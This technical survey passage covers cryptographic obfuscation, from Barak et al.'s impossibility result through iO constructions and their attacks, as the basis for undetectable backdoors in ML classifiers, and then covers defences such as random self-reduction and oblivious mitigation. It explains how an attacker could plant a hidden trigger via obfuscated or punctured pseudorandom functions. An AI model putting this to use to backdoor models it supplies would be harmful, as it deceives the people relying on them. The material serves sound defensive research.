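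Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can ensure, for every circuit, that someone who reads the obfuscated code learns no more than someone who can only run it. An obfuscator that did this would make planting a backdoor simple. The attacker would flip one answer of a pseudorandom function and obfuscate the result, and reading the code would help a defender no more than running it.

### The counterexample

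Let α and β be two random n-bit strings. Let C be the program that outputs β on the input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Let D be the program that takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone can run C and D but cannot read them. With n = 100, finding α by trial takes around 10³⁰ attempts. Until they find α, C behaves just like a program Z that always outputs zeros, and D outputs 0 on every program they manage to write. So they cannot tell whether the pair is (C, D) or (Z, D).

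Someone who has the code can tell C from Z at once by giving the code to D as input. D outputs 1 for C's code and 0 for Z's. Obfuscation cannot prevent this test, because an obfuscated version of C still outputs β on α. The same problem arises when C and D are combined into a single program, with one extra input bit to choose between them.

The argument has to change for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length and the combined circuit is too long to be its own input. Barak and colleagues solved this problem with encryption. In their version, D supplies an encrypted copy of α. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, it also returns an encryption of that gate's output. Someone who has C's circuit can then evaluate it gate by gate on the encrypted α and use D to check whether the result decrypts to β, but this is not possible without the circuit because it specifies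 which gates to evaluate.

This encryption requires one-way functions, but Barak and colleagues also showed that a virtual black-box obfuscator for all circuits would yield one-way functions. The impossibility therefore holds without any unproved assumption.

### Why iO escapes, and how good it is

iO, which Barak and colleagues proposed in the same paper, only has to hide differences between circuits that behave identically. C and Z behave differently on α, so an indistinguishability obfuscator may reveal which is which. The test with D also works on every program for C, however someone wrote it. It therefore gives the same answer for any two equivalent programs and is useless for telling their obfuscations apart.

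In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that efficient iO is the best possible obfuscation, meaning that it leaks no more than any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. This follows from the padding argument in the previous section. The guarantee is only relative to those other programs. Every program for the combined function of C and D reveals α to a reader, so an iO version reveals it too.

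### The first candidate and the attacks on it

Barak and colleagues showed that iO exists, but their construction, which searches for the alphabetically first equivalent circuit, is inefficient. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues proposed the first efficient candidate in 2013. Its core handles only shallow circuits, whose depth (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output) is at most a constant times log n.

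The reason is a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s, which shows how to convert a circuit of depth d into a list of at most 4ᵈ instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and uses it to select one of two 5 × 5 matrices. Multiplying the selected matrices in order gives the identity matrix if the circuit outputs 0 and some other fixed matrix if it outputs 1. The bound on the number of instructions is about a million at depth 10, but more than 10⁶⁰ at depth 100.

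The obfuscator then multiplies the matrices by random matrices that cancel out over the whole product, and encodes the entries with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone add encoded numbers, multiply them up to a set number of times, and test whether the final result is zero, but ideally do nothing else.

The zero test was the weak point. The available multilinear maps hide each number with a little random noise, and a successful zero test reveals a value that depends on this noise and on the secret parameters. In a zeroizing attack, the attacker collects many such values to get equations to solve. Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues broke one family of multilinear maps this way in 2015, and Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia broke the main use of another in 2016. Also in 2016, Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry applied the method to obfuscators. They found pairs of equivalent programs that an efficient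 algorithm could tell apart after obfuscation, which iO must prevent.

### Obfuscation from better-studied assumptions

Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai announced a construction of indistinguishability obfuscation in 2020 and published it in 2021. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) calls their construction a landmark. The construction's security proof rests on four assumptions that cryptographers had mostly studied for other purposes.

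One assumption is learning with errors, or LWE. Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many random linear equations in them, each with a small error added, all modulo q. For example, with q = 17 and the secret (3, 5), the equation with coefficients 2 and 7 has the exact value 2·3 + 7·5 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17. The published value might be 8. The assumption is that, for long secrets, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the published values from random numbers.

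Learning parity with noise (LPN) over a large field is similar, except that most of the equations are exact and a small, unknown fraction have completely random values. Here too, the whole list should look random.

In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits, such as five. The assumption requires that the generator still stretch its seed substantially, for instance from 10,000 bits to 100,000.

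The remaining assumption, called SXDH, concerns bilinear maps, which exist on certain elliptic curves. One encodes a number a as gᵃ, where g is a fixed element of a group and recovering a is believed to be hard. A bilinear map lets anyone multiply a number encoded in one group by a number encoded in another, but only once. SXDH is the assumption that, given encodings of a and b in the same group, nobody can efficiently tell an encoding of the product ab in that group from an encoding of a random number. The bilinear map doesn't help with this because it can't multiply two numbers encoded in the same group.

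Garg and colleagues needed a long chain of hidden multiplications, so they needed a multilinear map. Jain, Lin and Sahai reduced the chain to one multiplication. Their construction masks intermediate results with long pseudorandom strings, which it has to produce in encoded form, and even a local generator multiplies more than two seed bits together. They therefore publish the seed encrypted using LPN. Because most LPN equations have no error, a largely public calculation gets most of the output right. A short correction fixes the few errors, and it multiplies hidden numbers only in pairs, which a bilinear map can handle.

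In 2022 the same three researchers removed LWE from the list of assumptions. In 2024 Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the local generator with sparse LPN, in which each noisy equation involves only a few secret bits. Both papers use a different assumption about bilinear maps, the decisional linear assumption (DLIN). Under DLIN, given group elements u, v and w together with uᵃ and vᵇ, it is hard to tell wᵃ⁺ᵇ from a random element.

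| Assumption | Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021 | Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022 | Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear maps | SXDH | DLIN | DLIN |
| LPN over a large field | yes | yes | yes |
| Local pseudorandom generator | yes | yes | no |
| LWE | yes | no | no |
| Sparse LPN | no | no | yes |

All three constructions need these problems to be subexponentially hard, meaning that, for some constant c > 0, even algorithms running in time 2^(nᶜ) fail. They need this because their security proofs change the program on one input at a time, which takes exponentially many steps, unlike the backdoor proof. The backdoor theorem needs only ordinary iO, but the known ways of building iO rely on this stronger assumption.

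### Quantum computers

All three constructions depend on the difficulty of recovering a from gᵃ, but a large quantum computer could do this using Shor's 1994 algorithm. The constructions therefore give no reason to believe the backdoor theorem holds against a defender with such a machine. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) states that no iO from well-founded assumptions is known to resist quantum attacks.

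Most attempts at quantum-resistant iO use LWE, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, describe the approach that many of them share. Given LWE, it is enough to obfuscate circuits whose truth tables are small enough to write out. The obfuscator may take as long as writing out the whole table, but the obfuscated circuit must be noticeably shorter than the table. For example, if the table has a million entries, the obfuscated circuit might have to fit in 250,000 bits.

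The obfuscator encrypts the circuit homomorphically, so anyone can compute on it without decrypting it. The user computes an encrypted truth table, and the obfuscator publishes a short hint that decrypts the table and is meant to reveal nothing else. But the hint also leaks information about the errors that make LWE secure. Each proposal therefore needs a new assumption that the LWE equations stay secure even when the hint is public.

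Hsieh and colleagues report that cryptographers found attacks or counterexamples for every earlier assumption that supported iO in this way. In most cases the attacker could use the hint alone, or what it leaked about the errors, without solving LWE. Some counterexamples apply only to contrived versions of a scheme, so they refute the general assumption but don't break every construction that uses it.

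Their own assumption, called circular security with random opening, uses a different kind of hint. If a hint satisfies an equation only approximately, anyone can subtract one side from the other and obtain a combination of the secret errors. The new hints are the random numbers used to produce certain encryptions of zero, and they satisfy their equation exactly, so the subtraction gives zero. The hints also look random on their own. The designers found no way to extend known attacks to this assumption. That is encouraging, but it is mainly their own analysis of an assumption from 2025, and several earlier proposals also looked sound when they were new. Another proposal, *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025), combines an older lattice problem, NTRU, with a new variant of LWE.

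*Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications* (IACR, 2024) weakens full iO by restricting it to functions whose outputs look random. This weaker notion may be enough for the theorem, because the original and intermediate circuits in the backdoor attack compute the same pseudorandom function, as long as it still holds when the defender knows the trigger.

The announced construction relies on LWE and evasive LWE. Roughly, evasive LWE assumes that a certain kind of hint is safe to reveal if everything one gets by directly multiplying with it already looks random. Huang, Hung and Yamada (2025) write in *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE* that cryptographers consider the most general version, where the random choices behind the hint stay private, quite implausible. Hsieh and colleagues found further counterexamples to that version. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive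 and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues also attacked versions with public random choices, which many had thought safe.

Obfuscating pseudorandom functions is not much easier than obfuscating all circuits. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that a suitable average-case iO for pseudorandom functions, together with LWE, yields iO for all circuits, provided both are subexponentially secure. A quantum-resistant obfuscator of this kind, built for use in backdoors, would therefore also give iO for all circuits under the same LWE assumption.

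Some candidates avoid LWE hints. Ran Canetti and colleagues proposed in 2024 to obfuscate a circuit by local mixing, repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with equivalent ones. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) explains that security then depends on a fairly weak kind of obfuscation for random circuits and on a pseudorandomness assumption. No quantum attack on local mixing is known, but Hsieh and colleagues consider its security poorly understood because it has not been reduced to any simply stated hard problem.

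LWE itself could also fail. In 2026 cryptographers worried for about a week about a possible fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to the lattice problems behind LWE. The attack appeared to be wrong, according to a later addition to the notes for the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

### What an obfuscator costs

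An obfuscator that runs in polynomial time may still be useless in practice. In *Idea*, Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) implemented the candidate of Garg and colleagues and found it far from practical. Eleven years later, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also describes the constructions based on well-founded assumptions as far from practical.

The most active attempt at an implementation is Machina iO, a project of the Ethereum Foundation. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the project, obfuscating a four-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. If a circuit has four input bits and one output bit, publishing its sixteen-bit truth table would obfuscate it perfectly. The experiment is a useful measurement of the method, but so far the method has only handled circuits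 small enough to obfuscate by publishing their truth tables.

Even these resource requirements understate the problem, because the team's software was incomplete. Suegami's (2025) slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, list its limitations. It encrypted a stored key instead of a whole circuit, its original pseudorandom function could not be proven secure, and the security of its parameters might have been overestimated. It also lacked the last step, which turns the obfuscation of random-looking functions into full iO. In that step, the obfuscator hides C(x) by combining it with a hash of x so that the outputs look random, and the user computes the same hash to recover C(x). The security proof treats the hash function as an idealised random function.

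Earlier designs were especially slow because they feed in the input one bit at a time and run an entire encryption algorithm inside the obfuscated program for each bit. Diamond iO, a scheme by Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), replaces this step with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster. The rest of the calculation now takes most of the time, and they still describe iO as far from practical. The scheme's security depends on the private version of evasive LWE and on a further new assumption. Suegami argues that changes to its pseudorandom function can avoid the recent attacks.

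*Machina iO*, the project roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group, sets a 2026 goal of obfuscating functions with at least 64 input bits, too many for the truth table to be printed. It lists the project as 10% complete. A supplier like Snoogle therefore could not yet carry out the proof's attack on a real classifier. This does not affect the theorem, which depends only on whether a polynomial-time obfuscator exists.

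### From simple classes to all circuits

For some function classes, iO is trivial because every function has a standard form that one can compute efficiently. One example is parities, which output 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Running any circuit for a parity on n bits on the n inputs that contain a single 1 shows which bits the parity depends on, and one can then write a standard circuit for those bits. Equivalent circuits produce the same standard circuit, so even someone with unlimited time can't tell which was the original. The same method works for circuits with few enough inputs to write out the truth table. It also works for ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the input bits in a fixed order, because Randal Bryant showed in 1986 how to reduce them to a unique smallest form.

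Trivial iO doesn't make backdoors undetectable, because the attack also needs a pseudorandom function in the class. The class of parities contains none, and a defender who knows that the original function is a parity can compute its value on any input from its values on other inputs.

Other classes allow obfuscation stronger than iO, even though Barak and colleagues ruled this out for circuits in general. In 2017 Daniel Wichs and Giorgos Zirdelis, and independently Rishab Goyal, Venkata Koppula and Brent Waters, used LWE to obfuscate compute-and-compare programs. Such a program (a password check is a simple case) calculates a function g(x), compares the result with a stored string y, and outputs a message if they match. If y looks random to anyone who knows g, the obfuscated program hides g, y and the message.

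Assuming only that LWE is hard, an attacker can use these programs to hide a trigger from a static examiner. At runtime, they are as easy to catch as the circuit from the previous section that outputs 0 on every input but one.

Most circuit classes are harder to obfuscate. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an obfuscator that made equivalent circuits indistinguishable even to observers with unlimited time would imply a result in complexity theory that most researchers think very unlikely. This holds even for formulas that are an AND of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. Such formulas are very simple to evaluate, but checking whether two of them are equivalent can be extremely difficult. Any obfuscator for these formulas probably has to rely on the observer having limited time.

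Garg and colleagues showed how to use an obfuscator for shallow circuits to obfuscate all polynomial-size circuits. The obfuscator publishes two homomorphic encryptions of a large circuit C, under different keys. The user runs both on the input x and obtains two encryptions of C(x). A small obfuscated program decrypts one of them after checking a proof that the user did the calculation correctly. Without this check, the user could use the program to decrypt C itself. Decryption and proof-checking are both shallow calculations, so an obfuscator for shallow circuits can obfuscate this program.

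The construction uses two encryptions to make the security proof work. To replace C with an equivalent circuit C′, the proof first changes the encryption that the small program isn't using. It then switches the program to the other key, and iO hides the switch because both encryptions still give the same answers. Finally, it changes the remaining encryption.

With LWE-based homomorphic encryption and a suitable proof system, iO for shallow circuits is enough to construct iO for all polynomial-size circuits. But the obfuscated version of a shallow circuit may not be shallow, so this result does not settle whether shallow circuits are defendable.

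### Why the theorem also needs one-way functions

The theorem must assume one-way functions as well as iO, because iO could exist in a world where no such functions exist, and in that world the theorem would be false.

Indistinguishability obfuscators would exist if P = NP, which means roughly that any solution that can be checked efficiently can also be found efficiently. Most researchers think P = NP is false, but nobody has proved this. If P = NP, one could obfuscate a circuit C by finding the alphabetically first circuit of the same size with the same behaviour. The obfuscator would build the new circuit one bit at a time, checking at each step whether some equivalent circuit starts with the bits chosen so far. To check whether a proposed circuit is equivalent to C, it would search for an input on which the two disagree. Such an input is easy to check, so the search for it would be efficient.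 Proposed circuits could therefore be checked efficiently, which would make the search over circuits efficient too.

One-way functions, by contrast, could not exist if P = NP. Inverting a function means finding an input that gives a known output, and anyone can check a candidate by computing the function. Pseudorandom functions could not exist either, since one could search for a key that produces the observed outputs.

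Polynomial-size circuits would then be PAC learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm could approximate any of them to any desired accuracy from random labelled examples. The learner would search for a circuit that fits all its examples. If each circuit in the class has a 10,000-bit description, the class contains at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. With about 700,000 examples, there is therefore at least a 99% chance that every circuit that fits them all is wrong on at most 1% of inputs.

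Christiano and colleagues prove that efficiently learnable classes are efficiently defendable. If P = NP, polynomial-size circuits are efficiently learnable and therefore efficiently defendable, even though iO also exists in that case.

But the gap between the two assumptions is smaller than it looks. In 2014 Ilan Komargodski and colleagues showed how to construct a one-way function from iO under an assumption only slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Their function h maps the obfuscator's random bits r to the obfuscation those bits produce of a circuit that always outputs 0. Anyone who could invert h could also decide whether a given circuit C ever outputs 1, a problem as hard as any in NP. They would obfuscate C and try to find an r for which h(r) equals the result.

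If C never outputs 1, its obfuscation is indistinguishable from that of the always-0 circuit (once both have the same size), so the inverter should succeed about as often as usual. If C outputs 1 somewhere, no r makes h(r) equal to the obfuscation of C, because h(r) always outputs 0. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* notes that this simple argument needs an obfuscator that never changes a circuit's behaviour, although a more complicated version tolerates occasional errors.

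The backdoor theorem therefore still requires iO, but it can replace the assumption of one-way functions with the assumption that no efficient randomised algorithm can solve NP problems in the worst case, even if the algorithm only has to succeed on infinitely many input lengths rather than all of them.

### Hiding the cut in the key

The attacker may not need iO if ARC's suggestion of using a private puncturable pseudorandom function works. With such a function, even someone who knows two candidate points can't tell at which one the owner punctured the key. Evaluating the key at the punctured point must therefore give a plausible value unrelated to the function's true output, rather than an error.

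Dan Boneh, Kevin Lewi and David Wu introduced such functions and first built them from tools as strong as obfuscation. In 2017 Boneh, Sam Kim and Hart Montgomery built them from standard lattice assumptions such as LWE. That year Zvika Brakerski and colleagues also used LWE to build a more general version, whose key can be made to fail on a whole set of inputs without revealing the set. Suegami lists that work as one source of a technique in Diamond iO for computing on private data.

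No full proof of ARC's suggestion seems to have been published, but one might go as follows, without the attacker obfuscating anything. The attacker draws a key K and a random point r, and submits as f the circuit that evaluates the function with K{r}, the key punctured at r. After learning the trigger x*, it submits as f* the same circuit with K{x*} in place of K{r}. The two functions can differ only at r and x*, a fraction 2/2ⁿ of inputs. Privacy makes (f, x*) and (f*, x*) computationally indistinguishable, and (f, x*) has the same distribution as (f, x) because x* is random and independent of f.

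The weak point is the value at the trigger. A function with one output bit has only two possible values, so the unrelated bit that K{x*} gives at x* equals the correct bit about half the time. The attacker then has no valid backdoor and loses that branch of the game. A defender could accept everything and win about three quarters of the time:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

No efficient defender could do noticeably better, because the correct bit at x* looks random to anyone who has only K{x*}. This result is weaker than the original theorem, which limits the defender to almost exactly one half, but it would still show that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, since the definition requires a defender to reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough. A full proof would also have to handle the small errors that lattice-based functions can make at points other than x*.

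If such a proof works, LWE could replace both assumptions, because it implies one-way functions. The impossibility would then also apply to defenders with quantum computers, as long as LWE is hard for quantum computers. The attacker would need neither bilinear maps nor a 50-gigabyte program for a four-bit circuit.

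## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who cannot recognise the trigger might still make it harmless by giving each customer the answer the honest classifier would have given. In *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann (2026) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

This kind of mitigation fails for polynomial-size circuits under the same two assumptions as before, for a reason closely tied to the failure of detection. Mitigation can succeed when the correct answers follow a pattern the defender knows in advance.

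### Why repair fails for circuits

The negative answer follows from the theorem on circuits and needs no new cryptography. To repair an answer, a defender must predict the original function's exact answer on the given input, which Christiano and colleagues remark is equivalent to runtime detection.

Let a repairer R be an efficient algorithm that takes a function f′ and an input x′ and returns one corrected bit. As in the backdoor game, the pair (f′, x′) is either clean (the original function with a random input) or backdoored (the backdoored function with its trigger). Outputs are single bits, so the backdoored function's answer on its trigger is the opposite of the correct one. R therefore repairs the answer on a backdoored pair, or spoils it on a clean pair, exactly when its bit differs from f′(x′).

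Anyone can check whether the two bits differ by running R, running f′ and comparing. This gives a detection strategy: accept if the bits agree and reject if they differ. Let c be the probability that R changes the output on a clean pair, and let r be the probability that it changes the output on a backdoored pair. The strategy wins the game with probability

(1 − c)/2 + r/2 = 1/2 + (r − c)/2.

Against the attack that combines obfuscation with a punctured key, no efficient strategy wins with probability above 1/2 + η, where η is negligible. Therefore

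r ≤ c + 2η.

Suppose R leaves 99% of clean outputs unchanged, so c = 0.01. It then repairs at most 1% of triggers, plus a negligible amount, so at least about 99% still produce the planted output. If R could repair 90% of triggers while changing only 1% of clean outputs, comparing outputs would win the game 94.5% of the time, which the theorem rules out.

R can repair more triggers only by spoiling clean answers at the same rate. A repairer that tosses a coin fixes half the triggers and spoils half the clean answers, and one that always flips the output fixes every trigger and spoils every clean answer. If a thousand out of a million applications are triggers and R changes 1% of outputs in both groups, it fixes about 10 planted answers and spoils about 9,990 clean ones. Such changes improve overall accuracy only if more than half of the applications are triggers.

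Letting R refuse to answer when it is unsure doesn't help either. A detector could use the refusals, so the refusal rate must also be nearly the same on clean and backdoored pairs.

### Cleaning the whole circuit

The bank might prefer to clean the classifier once, before any customer applies. A cleaning procedure takes f′ and returns a new circuit g, perhaps by pruning rarely active gates or training a copy on the classifier's outputs.

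In the game, the defender can run the cleaning procedure on f′, evaluate the cleaned circuit g on x′, and compare the result with f′(x′). All of this takes polynomial time, so a cleaning procedure is also a repairer in the sense above, and the same bound applies. Suppose that cleaning an original circuit produces one that agrees with it on 99% of inputs on average. Then cleaning a backdoored circuit produces one that gives the planted answer on the trigger at least 99% of the time, less a negligible amount. The bound still holds if the defender runs several cleaning methods in sequence, because the whole sequence is still efficient.

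These percentages are averages over the attacker's random key and trigger, and they apply to the obfuscated pseudorandom functions from the proof. Other circuits, such as those that always output 0, are as easy to repair as to defend.

### Information that would break the argument

The argument assumes that the defender computes its repaired answer from f′ and x′ alone. A defender with the attacker's key K could compute and return C_K(x′). A defender with a trusted copy of f could run that instead, and would need the purchased circuit only if the copy were slow or rarely available. A record of how the supplier built the circuit could also help if it revealed K.

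Independent knowledge of the correct answers also helps, but only if it includes information about the answer at the trigger. Correctly labelled examples aren't enough. In the attack, f and f* disagree on a single input, so the correct labels for a million random 100-bit inputs would match the outputs of f* unless the trigger happened to be among them, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁴. The defender could have produced the same labels by running f*. To recover the correct answer at x*, the defender needs a rule that connects it to answers elsewhere, and someone without the key has no such rule for a pseudorandom function.

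Alam and Saalmann also describe a way to restrict the attacker by requiring the supplier to attach a short cryptographic proof that it carried out the agreed training. Such proofs are difficult in practice because modern models are so large, and a supplier could still train faithfully on false data.

### Answering a question by asking two random ones

Suppose inputs are pairs of numbers modulo 17 and the correct answer is given by the linear function h(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ modulo 17. The defender knows that h is linear but doesn't know its coefficients. It has a model f′ that is right on most inputs, and it wants the correct answer at x = (2, 7), where the attacker has made f′ output 12.

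The defender draws a random list r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Linearity guarantees that

h(x + r) − h(r) = h(x).

If r = (10, 4), then x + r = (12, 11). The model outputs 6 on (12, 11) and 16 on (10, 4), and 6 − 16 is 7 modulo 17. This is the correct value, since 3·2 + 5·7 = 41, which is also 7 modulo 17. The defender got it without running the model on (2, 7).

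The attacker may have corrupted other inputs too. Suppose the inputs are longer lists and f′ is wrong on 1% of them, chosen by the attacker. The list r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, whatever x is. Each question therefore has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one of the two does is at most 2%. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh random lists and takes the most common result. With 11 repetitions, or 22 questions, the probability that most of the results are wrong is about 3 in 100 million. This holds even if the attacker knows the procedure and chooses x, because the attacker cannot predict r.

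This technique, called random self-reduction, goes back to 1980s work on correcting faulty programs. It turns a question about one input, which an attacker may have targeted, into questions about random inputs, on which the model is usually right.

Both questions have to be random over the whole set of inputs. Alam and Saalmann introduce the idea with a faulty calculator. To find x + y, the user picks a random r, computes (x + r) + (y − r) instead, and repeats this with new values of r. This works if the calculator's errors are scattered at random. But an attacker could corrupt every pair of numbers with one particular total. Modulo 1,000, those pairs are only 0.1% of all pairs, but if x + y has that total, every repetition uses one of them. To avoid this, the user shifts the two numbers independently, asking for (x + r) + (y + s) and for r + s, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

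Even an untrustworthy model can help a defender recover a linear function when the available examples contain errors. Without errors, n well-chosen examples determine the function's n coefficients, so the defender would not need the model. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 work on oblivious defence, cryptographers believe that learning a parity from random examples with noisy labels is hard, but it becomes easy if the learner can choose the inputs. The model lets the defender do this, because the defender can query it on any input.

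A similar method works for polynomials over a finite field, such as the numbers modulo a large prime. To repair the answer at x*, the defender picks a random direction b and asks the model about the points x* + b, x* + 2b and so on, up to x* + (d + 1)b, where d is the polynomial's degree. Each point is uniformly random on its own. Along this line, the truth is a polynomial p in one variable, and d + 1 values are enough to find p(0), the answer at x*. For a quadratic, the formula is

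p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, all three values are right at least 97% of the time. More generally, if the error rate is at most 1/(3(d + 1)), all d + 1 values are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure independently and taking the majority answer brings the probability of a correct result as close to 1 as needed.

### What secure mitigation means

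Machine-learning models usually take real numbers as input, and the correct answers are at best roughly linear, so Goldwasser and colleagues needed a definition of success that allows for some error. Here the correct labels come from nature, and the attacker picks the input x* and may supply any model that is accurate on average.

The defender first tests the model's accuracy on honestly labelled examples, so it needs no assumptions about the model. It then runs a mitigator, which is secure if its output has nearly the same distribution as the output of some ideal procedure that never saw the supplied model. For example, the ideal procedure could be the bank honestly training its own model. The defender may still get a wrong answer at x*, as it might from an honest model, but the attacker has almost no influence over whether it does.

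Retraining from scratch would satisfy this definition trivially, so a mitigator is useful only if it needs far fewer resources. A global mitigator returns a whole clean model, while a local mitigator returns one clean answer for a given input, which can take far fewer resources. The paper's mitigators are all black-box, so obfuscating the model does not affect them.

### Nearly linear answers

The shift by r can fail when inputs are real numbers. If the inputs fill a bounded convex region, x* + r can fall outside it. Even when x* + r falls inside, its distribution depends on x*, and the attacker could corrupt the points where it is likely to land.

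Goldwasser and colleagues instead use two points on a line through x*. The defender draws a uniformly random point x from the region and follows the line from x* through x to the boundary. It then draws a second point x′ on this segment so that x′, by itself, is also uniformly random over the region.

The defender has to draw x′ from the segment with density proportional to ρⁿ⁻¹, where ρ is the distance from x* and n is the dimension, which puts most points near the boundary. Picking x′ evenly along the segment would put too many points near x*. For example, if the region is the unit ball in 100 dimensions and x* is its centre, half of the points picked evenly along a radius lie within distance 1/2 of the centre, but only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume does.

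Given the model's values at distances ρ and ρ′ from x*, the defender extends a straight line back to distance 0. Its estimate is

(1 − λ)·f′(x) + λ·f′(x′), where λ = ρ/(ρ − ρ′).

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and ρ′ = 0.8, so λ = 9, and the model's values at the two points are 4.7 and 4.4. The estimate is −8 × 4.7 + 9 × 4.4 = 2. If each value may be off by 0.01, the estimate may be off by up to 0.17. The two points tend to lie close together and far from x*, so small errors in the model grow when the defender extends the line back to x*. The defender discards any round in which λ exceeds 4n in absolute value, which leaves at least an eighth of the rounds on average, and takes the median of the remaining estimates.

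Their theorem assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region inside the n-dimensional unit ball. It also assumes that, except on a fraction ε of at most 1% of cases, the correct labels and the model's predictions of them lie within δ/(20n) of some linear function, which may include a constant term. The mitigator's answer then lies within δ of that function at every input x*, except with probability negligible in a security parameter s that the defender chooses. The mitigator queries the model a number of times proportional to s, regardless of n, and needs no honest examples beyond those for the accuracy test. Fitting a new linear model would take at least on the order of n examples.

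The limit is 1% because some rounds are discarded. Up to 4% of all rounds may involve a bad label or prediction. In the worst case, only an eighth of the rounds are kept and all the bad ones are among them. Bad rounds then make up at most 32% of those kept, which is too few to control the median.

The supplied model must be very accurate. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 when n = 100, it must predict to within 0.00005 on 99% of inputs. Even then, the attacker can choose where the answer falls within the permitted error. If the bank approves every applicant whose score is above zero, the attacker could change the decision for an applicant whose correct score is within δ of zero.

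Goldwasser and colleagues offer two ways to limit this remaining influence. The first adds a random offset to the answer and then rounds it to a coarse grid. If the grid spacing is 10δ, the attacker can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%, but the possible error grows to 11δ. The second requires the noise in nature's labels to be well-behaved and independent of the input. The defender uses some honest examples to estimate the attacker's constant bias and subtracts it. The attacker then can't shift the average answer at any input, and the error bound shrinks from δ to about δ/n^(1/10). This improves accuracy by a factor of only about two when n = 1,000, so the main benefit is the removal of bias.

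### Nearly polynomial answers

If the correct labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender draws d + 1 points on a line through x* by the same method and fits a polynomial in one variable. The number of queries is proportional to ds, whereas fitting a new polynomial would take at least about n^d examples.

The model's errors can now grow by a factor of up to (nd²)^d, times a further constant for each degree. For a quadratic in 100 variables, this is 160,000 before the constants, so the supplied model must be extremely accurate. A better method might reduce this growth, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of roughly n^d is unavoidable in a closely related problem where the defender must recover the exact function. Errors did not grow this way over a finite field, because each value was either exactly right or wrong.

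### Producing a clean model

For functions with yes-or-no inputs, it is sometimes possible to clean the whole model. Write each input bit as +1 or −1. Any function of these bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if all its nonzero coefficients are at least τ in absolute value. The majority of three bits is ½-heavy.

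The mitigator first queries the supplied model to find which parities have large coefficients. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this efficiently, even though there are 2ⁿ parities. The mitigator then discards the model and estimates the coefficients of those parities from clean examples.

This removes every backdoor because the supplied model affects the result only through the list of parities, and the attacker cannot change that list. If the model and a τ-heavy function are both close enough to the correct labels, their coefficients differ by at most τ/3. For the majority function, this means the model's coefficients on the four parities with nonzero coefficients are at least 1/3 in absolute value, and all its others are at most 1/6. The algorithm lists every parity whose coefficient is at least 1/3 in absolute value and none whose coefficient is below 1/4, so it produces the same four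 parities for every model the attacker could have supplied.

The theorem requires uniformly random inputs, and a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² both for the supplied model and for the nearest τ-heavy function. When outputs are +1 or −1, this means that at most a fraction (τ/12)² of answers can be wrong. With τ = ½ this is about 0.17%, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a 99% accurate model of the majority function. The method seems to need some limit of this kind, because if the permitted error were as large as τ², the attacker could delete one of the parities, and the list would depend on which one it deleted.

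| Correct labels | Output | Required accuracy of the supplied model | Questions to the model | Honest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | one answer, within δ | within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs | proportional to s | none |
| Nearly polynomial, degree d | one answer, within δ | within about δ/(nd²)^d, up to constants, on all but a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs | proportional to ds | none |
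| Near a τ-heavy function | a clean model | mean squared error at most (τ/6)² | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | polynomial in 1/τ and s, and in the inverse of the extra error allowed |

Honest examples in the table exclude those for the accuracy test.

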